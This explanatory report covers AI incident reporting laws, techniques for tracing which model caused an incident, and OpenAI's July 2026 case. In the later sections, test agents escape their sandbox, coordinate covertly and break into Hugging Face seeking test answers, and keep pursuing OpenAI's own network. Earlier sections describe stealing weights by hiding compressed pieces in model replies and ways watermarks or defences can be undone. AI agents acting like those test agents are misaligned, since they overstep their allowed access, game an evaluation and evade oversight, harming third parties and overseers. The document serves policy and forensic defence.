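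Outside auditors are a second possible source of information. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to a model's internals and training process, and to the company's governance records and staff. They also want auditors to carry out extra reviews after serious incidents. They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but they don't think the top two levels are feasible yet. An audit after an incident would therefore give outsiders much better information than a press release, but the company could still withhold something.

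California has begun to provide for this route in law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in 2026. One creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Illinois requires large developers to have an annual independent audit (LaRoche, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

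The third route is a legal duty to report. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), California lets AI companies design their own precautions because they hold much of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that the state can check. Whether this helps with a theft or an attack depends on which events the law covers.

### What counts as a reportable incident

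California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control.
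- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, and so does Illinois's SB 315.

If a spy copies the weights of a leading model and the developer finds out the next day, the developer has no duty under this definition to report the theft to California until somebody is hurt. By then the spy may have had the model for months. The intrusion into Claude Mythos Preview probably didn't qualify either, because the group apparently used the model without reaching its weights and nobody was injured. Even if a customer killed three people with a hosted model's help, the incident might fall outside the definition, because three deaths are too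 few to count as a catastrophe and nobody would have lost control of the model.

The European Union's rules are broader. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* distinguishes this duty from a separate one for high-risk AI systems. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can meet the first duty. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies can show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Under the Code, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of model weights, even if nobody has been hurt.

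The Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, so a company that hasn't signed might still dispute that it must report a theft that has caused no apparent harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also treats the extent of the duty as uncertain.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
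|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026 |
| Weight theft without proven harm | Not reportable in itself | Not reportable in itself | Reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
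| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Open-weight models | Covered if above the computing threshold | Covered if above the computing threshold | Covered if the model poses systemic risk |

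The deadlines also start at different points. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, which makes it harder to delay reporting by leaving an investigation unfinished. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

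The reports differ even more in content. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies reporting under the EU's Code give a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective measures and an analysis of the cause. They send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. California's form is enough to alert an official to an incident, but a responder could do little else with it.

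The Code also obliges its signatories to keep their incident records for at least five years. LaRoche objects that the American state laws require a report without specifying what evidence the developer must preserve or what investigation follows. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* relays the Commission's view that the early signs of an incident are often scattered and may be overwritten before the company notices anything. If a report arrives on day 15, the company may already have deleted the logs that the regulator asks for.

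### Reporting and open-weight models

Publishing a powerful model's weights doesn't exempt it from any of the three sets of rules. SB 53 counts making a model available for modification or copying as deploying it, so a developer has to publish the same safety information before releasing weights as it would before selling access. The EU's law exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not models with systemic risk.

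The duty to report incidents is much weaker in practice for an open model. The first of California's four categories hardly applies, because nobody can gain unauthorised access to weights that anyone may download. The others still apply, but the developer has to discover the incident first. It sees no logs from other people's machines, so it will probably learn of an attack from the news or the victim. The EU's Code partly allows for this by asking companies to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and firms that build on their models a way to report problems. California and New York will also take reports from the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page for California's reporting portal, promises confidentiality to members of the public who report, as well as to developers.

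People who alter an open model usually have no reporting duty under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Both laws define a frontier developer by the computing power the developer has used, or plans to use, in training. Someone who downloads a large model and removes its refusals with a few hours of fine-tuning falls far below the threshold, even if the altered model is more dangerous than the original.

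### Attempts to widen the duty

The state laws faced an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models turned out to have caused the break-in at Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to tell any state, though it chose to tell the public and also told the EU's AI Office. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap in his law a mistake.

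Arnold and Llerena think that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even if nobody has been harmed. They argue that a law requiring reports only after mass casualties would give the government little information it wouldn't get anyway. They also think the fourth category is circular, because the report is supposed to start an investigation, but a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the event shows a higher catastrophic risk, until somebody has investigated.

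Wider reporting duties would take staff away from containing incidents, and officials who receive hundreds of trivial reports may overlook the serious one. A company that has to report whatever its risk assessments find may also carry out fewer of them. Arnold and Llerena propose asking for a brief notice at first and details later, letting companies combine reports of minor incidents, and setting minimum requirements for risk assessments. This seems workable for theft in particular, because thefts of frontier weights should be too rare to overwhelm officials with reports, and a two-line notice would let a government start looking for the thief.

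California politics have moved in this direction. In August, OpenAI itself asked the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, Governor Newsom's office published recommendations to widen incident reporting and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. The legislature would still have to pass them, and even then a shutdown order couldn't shut down copies of a model whose weights had been published or stolen.

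### Sharing between companies

Developers can also inform each other without involving a government. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an agreement among its members to share information. The agreement covers vulnerabilities that could undermine a model's safety or security, threats involving unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A developer whose weights had just been stolen could presumably use it to warn its rivals the same day, though SB 53 might never require the developer to tell the state.

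There is little public evidence of how companies have used the agreement. The Future of Life Institute described its implementation and use as unclear, and found no visible sign that xAI systematically shares incident data with other companies. Anthropic says it shares distillation indicators, which is evidence of some exchange, though not necessarily under this agreement. Such a scheme is partly meant to keep information secret, so companies may be using it without leaving public evidence. But outsiders can't tell whether a warning about a theft would reach everyone who needed it.

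The membership also limits what the agreement can do. The companies share information with competitors that face the same attackers. Hospitals attacked by a misused model and the small firms that host open-weight models aren't members, although both may have information the members lack.

### Information that could help attackers

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this information. Until a developer repairs a filter, a precise account of how it missed a request also shows others how to get past it. If a company explains that it recognises harvesters by their shared payment cards, the harvesters will use different cards. Logs contain private conversations of customers who did nothing wrong. Leaked details have already helped intruders, as in the Mythos case, and each additional organisation that holds such details could leak them too.

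Brundage and colleagues accept that many security details should stay confidential, but argue that some people outside the company can still see them. Companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors, possible buyers and the specialists they hire to test their defences. An AI developer could let a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on its premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Regulators and the company's board might then receive the full report, and the public a redacted one. SB 53 takes a similar approach. It exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and requires a developer that cuts sensitive passages from its published safety documents to describe what it cut and why, and to keep the full version for five years.

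The reply is persuasive about regulators and auditors. It needs some adjustment for victims and cloud providers, who often have to act within hours and have no agreement with the developer. But they rarely need the information that would help an attacker most. A victim can use the times of the attack, the internet addresses involved and a list of the data that passed through the model, none of which reveals how the filters work. A cloud provider searching its machines for a stolen copy needs to know how to recognize it, but doesn't need the training data. The maker of a vulnerable program needs the details of that one flaw. If the developer sends each of them only what they can act on, it can respond quickly and still reveal little.

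Confidential reporting can also fail when the information stays with people who can't use it. Arnold and Llerena worry that reports will stay in state agencies with little authority or expertise, and want states to pass them to the federal government, which would take the lead if national security were at stake. They note that some state laws restrict sharing companies' assessments of their own internal model use, although those assessments may contain the earliest warnings. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, and New York's law lets the state send its reports to other government bodies. Neither law's reporting provisions require the developer or the state to tell the victim, or to warn other companies the same attacker might target. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to issue such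 warnings.

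## Finding out which model is behind an incident

If responders know which model an attacker used, they know whom to contact. If a company runs the model as a service, it can find the attacker's account and close it. If the model is open-weight, responders can download it and test what it can do with its refusals removed. If the attacker has a private copy of a closed model, somebody has stolen it, perhaps without the developer noticing.

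Identifying the model is easiest when responders have its files, for instance because police seized a server or someone posted the weights online. It is harder when they have only the model's output, such as a phishing email or the answers of a suspicious chat service. After a break-in, they may have only the traces left on the victim's computers, which contain the least information about the model.

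### Comparing a suspect file with known models

An unaltered copy is easy to recognise because its files are identical to the original's. But people who download or steal a model often fine-tune it or quantise it, storing each weight with fewer digits so the model fits on a smaller computer. To test whether two models share an origin, investigators look for similarities that survive such changes.

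*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that relies on training starting from random numbers. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units in an arbitrary order, and swapping two units along with their connections doesn't affect the model's answers. If two developers train models separately, the third unit in one will resemble the third unit in the other only by chance, but the third unit in a fine-tuned copy usually still resembles the third unit in the original. The test pairs each unit with the most similar unit in the other model, measures how well the pairs preserve the original order, and calculates how often unrelated models would match that closely by chance.

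Zhu and colleagues applied this test to all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture and picked out all 69 related pairs. One related model had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for the original. Someone who knows about the test can defeat it by shuffling the units. A second version compares two parts of each layer that an attacker must shuffle the same way to keep the model working. It withstood shuffling and the retraining of single layers, but it lacks the first version's mathematical guarantee against false matches.

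Anyone with a suspect file can run these tests without a secret key, but only against weights they have access to, which for outsiders means public ones. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and people guessed from its name and prompt format that it came from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive then confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an old, "watermarked" model that Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Zhu and colleagues later compared the weights and found that Miqu was related to Llama 2. But Mistral had never published its own version, so outsiders had to rely on the company's statement that the leaked model was Mistral's.

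When a closed model is stolen, only the developer has a legitimate copy to compare a suspicious file against. A cloud provider that finds such a file can send it to the developer, or the developer can let an auditor compare the two on the developer's premises. The comparison also works on parts of a model, so the developer could perhaps lend a trusted auditor a single layer.

These tests don't detect distillation, because a distilled model normally starts from its own random numbers. A comparison of Kimi K3 with Claude would therefore presumably find no relation, however much Claude's answers contributed to Kimi's training. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents another test based on weights, which separated altered copies from distilled models without error in experiments on small models. Such tests help an investigator tell whether someone stole a model's weights or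 collected its answers to train another model. A match may not show which of the two models came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) proposes using a third model from the same family to determine the order.

### Hiding a mark in the weights

A developer can prepare for a leak by watermarking each copy of a model. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this by reordering the model's units, which leaves its answers unchanged. Each customer's copy has a different order that encodes an identity number. If a copy appears online, the developer can compare it with the original weights to recover the number and identify the customer whose copy leaked.

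The mark survived fine-tuning, quantisation and the deletion of half the weights. But a customer who knows the method can reorder the units again without making the model worse. The developer would then still recognise the file as an unauthorised copy, but couldn't tell who leaked it. Only someone with the original weights can read this kind of mark, so for a closed model the developer has to check.

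### Compression and the forensic watermark

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) designed a mark specifically for stolen weights. They also argue that stealing weights may be easier than it looks, because a thief can compress a model much further than its developer would.

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run and need the result to work immediately, but a thief can accept a file that is useless until someone repairs it. Brown and colleagues replace each small group of weights with the closest entry in a short list of typical patterns, then compress the remaining error in the same way. After the theft, the thief repairs the model by rebuilding the weights and training it a little more.

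In one test, Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, was compressed from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After repair training on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in its original training, it scored 54.9% on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 56.5% before compression. A model that started from random weights and received the same repair training scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

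Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. They estimate that thieves could compress a model 16 to 100 times. The upper end is much less certain because it relies on how closely the compressed weights of larger models resemble the originals. The resemblance remained close for a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 even at 160 times, but they didn't test whether that model still worked well. When they compressed the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2 to about 1.5 bits per weight, its exam score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%. That model had only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain part of the drop.

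To see what compression does for a thief, they imagine an intruder who has broken into the servers running a model like GPT-4, but can get data out only through the model's ordinary replies. The intruder opens many accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the replies they receive. The theft takes *T* days:

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

*M* is the size of the model in bits and *c* is the fraction left after compression. *E* is the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts, and *s* is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. Brown and colleagues assume 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, up to 200,000 accounts and a share of one tenth. With 200,000 accounts, the formula gives these times:

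| What each account receives per day | No compression | 16 times | 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 375 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 7 days | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 9 hours | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |

A shorter theft also gives the defender less time to notice. If the chance of detection is 0.1% per day, as they assume, a thief limited to text would succeed about once in 400 attempts without compression and about two times in three with 16-fold compression. These figures are rough and don't account for the possibility that a busier thief is easier to notice. The harvesters that Anthropic caught had about 24,000 accounts, and with that many, each theft in the table would take about eight times as long.

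Brown and colleagues tested three defences. One was to fine-tune the model so that its weights had less in common with each other, which made compression only 3 to 10% harder. Another was to keep rearranging the weights on the server, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. An intruder can undo much of this mathematically. In the researchers' test, a few dozen training steps were enough to make a single layer usable again, though recovering all the layers at once was much harder.

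One proposed defence is a forensic watermark, which helps the developer investigate a theft but doesn't prevent it. To mark a copy of the model, the developer makes tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in a layer. Together, the changes encode 128 bits recording when and on which server the copy was made. Marking a copy takes about a tenth of a second on one AI chip. To read the record from a stolen file, an investigator needs the secret list of changed weights and the pattern of the changes, but not the original model. The developer could therefore share this secret with a cloud provider or an auditor so they can check for the mark, but if someone leaks it, a thief could use it to erase the mark.

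The mark survived fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of its raw bits were wrong afterwards, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole record. But this was a mild test, because a thief following the paper's own recipe would compress the weights drastically and then train on about a billion tokens, some 800 times as many. Brown and colleagues don't report testing the mark after that treatment, and they say they didn't test deliberate removal. Adding the mark looks like little enough trouble to be worth doing anyway, but it's unclear whether it would survive the thefts they are most worried about.

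### How much a matching mark proves

Suppose a developer has hidden a 64-bit mark in its model and finds that at least 60 of the bits match in a suspect file. If the file is unrelated and each bit independently has a one in two chance of matching, there are 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) equally likely patterns of matches and mismatches. Of these, 1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 + 635,376 = 679,121 have no more than four mismatches, so the probability of an unrelated file matching this closely is about 3.7 in 100 trillion.

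Chance matches could be much more common than they would be if the bits were fair coin flips, either because the method of reading them tends to produce ones or because neighbouring bits tend to agree. The developer can check this by trying to read the mark in many models that it knows are unrelated.

Testing many suspects also makes a false match more likely. If a single comparison produces a false match with probability *p*, then *N* independent comparisons produce at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Fernandez and colleagues use this correction when a developer has distributed many differently marked copies. If the developer compares a million unrelated files with one mark, the probability that any of them matches on 60 bits or more is about 1 in 27 million. If the developer compares each file with the marks of 1,000 customers, the probability rises to about 1 in 27,000, so a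 match is still strong evidence.

The number of suspects matters much more when the mark is damaged. Suppose fine-tuning has left only 48 matching bits. About one unrelated file in 26,000 would match at least that well, so the result would be fairly convincing for a single file found on a suspected thief's server. But in a search of a million files, about 39 unrelated ones would match at least that well. The same problem arises when investigators compare one suspect's behaviour with that of many known models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that limits errors across the whole list. In an experiment with 50 candidates, two of them related to the suspect, the method returned 2.1 models on average and included both related models 96% of the time.

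If a thief scrambles the mark, about 32 bits will match, just as in an unrelated model. A poor match therefore doesn't clear a suspect, and the developer should then compare the weights themselves. A strong match is still convincing evidence that the file descends from the marked copy, unless someone has obtained the secret and written the mark into another file. Investigators need other evidence to establish who stole the model and whether the thief used it in a particular attack.

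### Recognising a model by what it writes

When investigators have text but no files, a watermark added during generation can help. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and score each possible next token. In one common scheme, the host's software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select part of the vocabulary, the "green list", and raises the scores of the tokens on it. The list changes throughout the text, so readers are unlikely to notice the watermark. Watermarked text contains more green tokens than ordinary text, so someone with the key can detect the watermark by reconstructing the lists and counting those tokens.

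The host normally keeps the key needed to detect its watermark, so it has to check suspicious texts itself or offer a checking service. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that companies already use such watermarks in large services, but that anyone with the weights can switch them off. If a phishing email carries the watermark, it probably came through the host's service, and the host can search its logs for the account. An unmarked email could have come from a stolen copy, another model or a person.

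A developer can also build the preference for certain tokens into the weights. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) alters the model's last layer, which produces the scores, so that the model favours similar green lists for texts with similar meanings. The developer publishes the altered layer and keeps the original secret. To check a text, the developer calculates how likely each version of the model is to produce it. Anyone with both layers could work out the mark and remove it, so outsiders have to send their texts to the developer. For the same reason, the method can't protect a model whose original weights are already public.

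In passages of 200 tokens, Bakshi and colleagues detected nearly all marked text while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked text. After another model had paraphrased the passages, they still detected 91% for one model and 79% for another. When they fine-tuned a model to follow instructions, the mark remained intact in news-style text, but they detected only 70% of the model's answers to instructions. A different method, in *OpenMarkX* (2025), detected 70% of marked text after 300 fine-tuning steps and 37% after 1,500, with a higher false-alarm rate of 5%. Gloaguen and colleagues had found that none of the earlier methods survived all the common changes people make to open models. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 of 10,000 unmarked emails, so a match can support other evidence but shouldn't be the only basis for an accusation.

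*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether a suspect model derives from a known one that doesn't require a watermark. A model memorizes the examples it saw late in training slightly better than earlier ones. The tester therefore gives the suspect model examples from the known model's training data and checks whether it predicts the later ones better. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of a pattern this strong arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. The tester needs to know the order of the training data, which usually only the developer knows.

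The same idea can work when investigators have only text. A few hundred tokens can be enough if the developer retrains copies of its model on the last part of the data in a different order. Without retraining, the method needs several hundred thousand tokens. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that compares a chat service's answers with a model the tester holds, but it assumes that nobody has adapted the service to evade the test, as a criminal might well do.

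Few developers of open models seem to have prepared to trace their models after an incident. Casper and colleagues looked at technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found no mention of watermarks or other ways of tracing a model for safety purposes, though some developers may use them without saying so.

### Working from the traces of an attack

An intruder's traces are mostly commands, file names and network connections. Many models would use the same command to list the files in a folder, so the command reveals little about which model chose it and leaves little room for a watermark. More traces don't necessarily help. The July 2026 intrusion left a log of more than 17,000 events, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, but Hugging Face still didn't know which model was involved when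 it disclosed the attack. OpenAI later made the connection by matching credentials, a hostname and an account.

Victims trying to identify the model will probably learn more by sending model hosts the times, internet addresses and stolen passwords from an attack than by studying the style of the commands. If the attacker ran the model on a private machine, investigators may have to find that machine before they can identify the model from its files.

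## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face: who knew what, and which models helped

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and the other was a more capable prototype that only a few OpenAI researchers used. Although nobody had told them to, the agents in the test got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test.

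The weights of the models involved stayed with OpenAI, which developed and hosted the models and was their only user. The intrusion was therefore neither a theft of weights nor misuse by a customer. OpenAI had switched off many of the external safeguards it applies to its customers, to see what the models could do without them.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents that were stuck kept trying and eventually searched other companies' systems for solutions. Most of these agents already had the hidden answer, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's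 version of the grader didn't check this, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

The agents were supposed to work separately, but they used an internal OpenAI service as a message board. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages there and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents obtained passwords, access keys, and some internal data and private source code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models or datasets its users download.

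### What each company knew, and when

People at OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. In late May one team noticed that an agent was using the message board and that agents had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents had knocked out the internal service by overloading it, responders discovered that the agents had also gained administrator access to it. The responders rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. In its technical report, OpenAI admits that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

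The two companies' accounts give this sequence for the intrusion itself:

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 July | Receives scattered alerts, recognises an intrusion and cuts it off on 13 July | Is running the agents but hasn't noticed that they are attacking another company |
| 16 July | Announces how the intruder got in and what it reached, without knowing which model was responsible | Has not connected the announcement with its own tests |
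| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI, one of its customers | Asks whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Is still investigating | Gets an alert about its own network and traces it to ExploitGym, but sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and realises that its models were probably responsible |
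| 21 July | Comments publicly on OpenAI's role | Announces that its models were responsible |

The companies found the link by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace credentials that Hugging Face already knew were stolen. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an account on a third company's service where the agents kept files. If Hugging Face had found the server's name by 17 July and mentioned it when OpenAI first got in touch, the two companies might have made the connection three days earlier.

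Hugging Face could therefore remove the intruder a week before anyone knew what it was, but it couldn't stop the agents from acting elsewhere. After 13 July they turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. Only OpenAI could shut them down. It began stopping ExploitGym runs after the alert of 19 July. By 23 July it had locked away the weights of that family of research models and reported that all work with them had stopped. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Even with full control of its models, OpenAI took ten days from the alert to find every version it needed to stop.

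The identification also depended on the attacker's operator coming forward. If a criminal had been running the agents on rented machines, nobody would have called Hugging Face on 20 July to ask it to replace its credentials. Hugging Face would still have closed the hole and rebuilt its machines, but it might never have learned which model was involved. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

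Most of what is known about the days after the attack comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated together without payment from OpenAI, but they concentrated on 7 to 13 July and didn't examine how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, while OpenAI's later technical report dates it to 17 July.

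Other developers had reason to wonder whether the same thing had happened to them. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Only Anthropic could do this search, because it holds the records. OpenAI also had records of its agents' work, but these were of little use to Hugging Face until someone at OpenAI knew to look at them.

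### Reading 17,000 events

Hugging Face used language models both to detect the attack and to investigate it. Its monitoring system uses a model to sort through security alerts, and the company discovered the intrusion when the system connected several of them, though later than it should have. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's own report, several tools had detected signs of the attack while it was under way, but the alerts weren't ranked as urgent or connected in time. Much of the activity took place on a weekend. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they previously didn't.

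Investigators had to work out from a log of about 17,600 actions which credentials the agents had touched and which actions had done real damage, since some were decoys. Hugging Face gave the log to analysis agents driven by a language model and finished in hours work that it says would normally take days.

Much of the agents' traffic was encoded, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after decoding it. A company that doesn't know which passwords were stolen can't replace only those. It can replace everything as a precaution, and Hugging Face began doing that for a wider set of credentials, but this disrupts more systems and takes longer.

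The company first tried to do the analysis with leading commercial models through their providers' APIs. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests. An investigator has to paste in large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the text alone often doesn't show whether the sender is studying an attack or preparing one.

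Others had already run into this problem. AppSec Santa (2026) described asking Claude to analyse a worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself) that targeted users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude's service refused, citing Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic had introduced real-time filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests with Claude Opus 4.7 in April, so the block wasn't specific to Hugging Face's logs.

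Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had released in mid-June. Hugging Face ran a quantised version on its own machines, so neither the attack data nor the credentials in it went to another company. The model helped to decode the hidden traffic and to build a tool for browsing the agents' actions. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes the attack and how the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate it.

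### Did an open model contain the attack?

Some of the press gave GLM-5.2 more credit than this. Shen's *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) and Udinmwen's *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (2026) both had headlines in which the Chinese model contained the attack. OpenAI (2026) may have encouraged this reading by announcing that Hugging Face had "already begun containment and forensic reconstruction with their own open-source models", which can be taken to mean that the models did both the containment and the reconstruction.

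The measures Hugging Face lists for containing the intrusion are conventional ones that a security team could have taken before language models existed. It closed the flaws the agents had come in through, removed their access from its clusters, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on what may run on its systems. The company's disclosure says it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the log. The analysis probably helped the team choose which credentials to replace first, but the agents would have lost their access even without it.

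The model that needed containing was OpenAI's prototype, not GLM-5.2. OpenAI could lock it away because, as far as anyone knows, there was no copy elsewhere. Z.ai couldn't have done the same if the agents had been running on GLM-5.2. The case therefore offers some support for both sides of the argument about open weights. An open model made the investigation easier, but OpenAI could withdraw the attacking model because it was closed.

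Hugging Face wrote that the attacker followed no usage policy, while the provider's policy blocked the defender. It advised other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident, but added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, went further, writing that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to stop American models from doing what Chinese models do (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Sacks was right that the guardrails got in Hugging Face's way, but the incident doesn't show how many attacks they prevent, which matters just as much. Models with weak safeguards also help attackers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue this about GLM-5.2's successor in *GLM-5.3 and the spread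 of advanced cyber capabilities*, though they write for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

GLM-5.2 was useful mainly because it answered Hugging Face's questions. Open weights don't guarantee this, because a developer can train an open model to refuse questions about malicious code, and the defender would then have to remove the refusals first. A closed model can also answer such questions if its provider relaxes the filters for selected customers. Hugging Face didn't choose GLM-5.2 for being better at the job, since it had tried the commercial models first. The open weights did let Hugging Face run the model in-house and without a provider's agreement.

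### Would verified access have been enough?

The obvious alternative is verified access, in which a provider checks who a customer is and what security work they do, then loosens the filters on that customer's account. This gives the provider information that the request itself lacks. OpenAI calls its scheme Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's already existed when Claude refused to analyse the worm, and OpenAI's seems to have been running before the intrusion.

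If Hugging Face had gained approval in June, a Claude model might have read the log in July. But Anthropic's earlier description of the programme covers only its Opus and Sonnet models, so Claude Opus might have cooperated while Claude Fable kept refusing. Approval also leaves some restrictions in place.

#### Speed

An application made during an attack may be approved too late. Helton, a security practitioner who was blocked by Claude, writes in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that approval came a few days after registering, with some limits. The agents did most of their damage to Hugging Face within three days. Delangue told Forlini that in the middle of an incident, a responder can't have an account that gets flagged or tools that refuse to examine malicious code.

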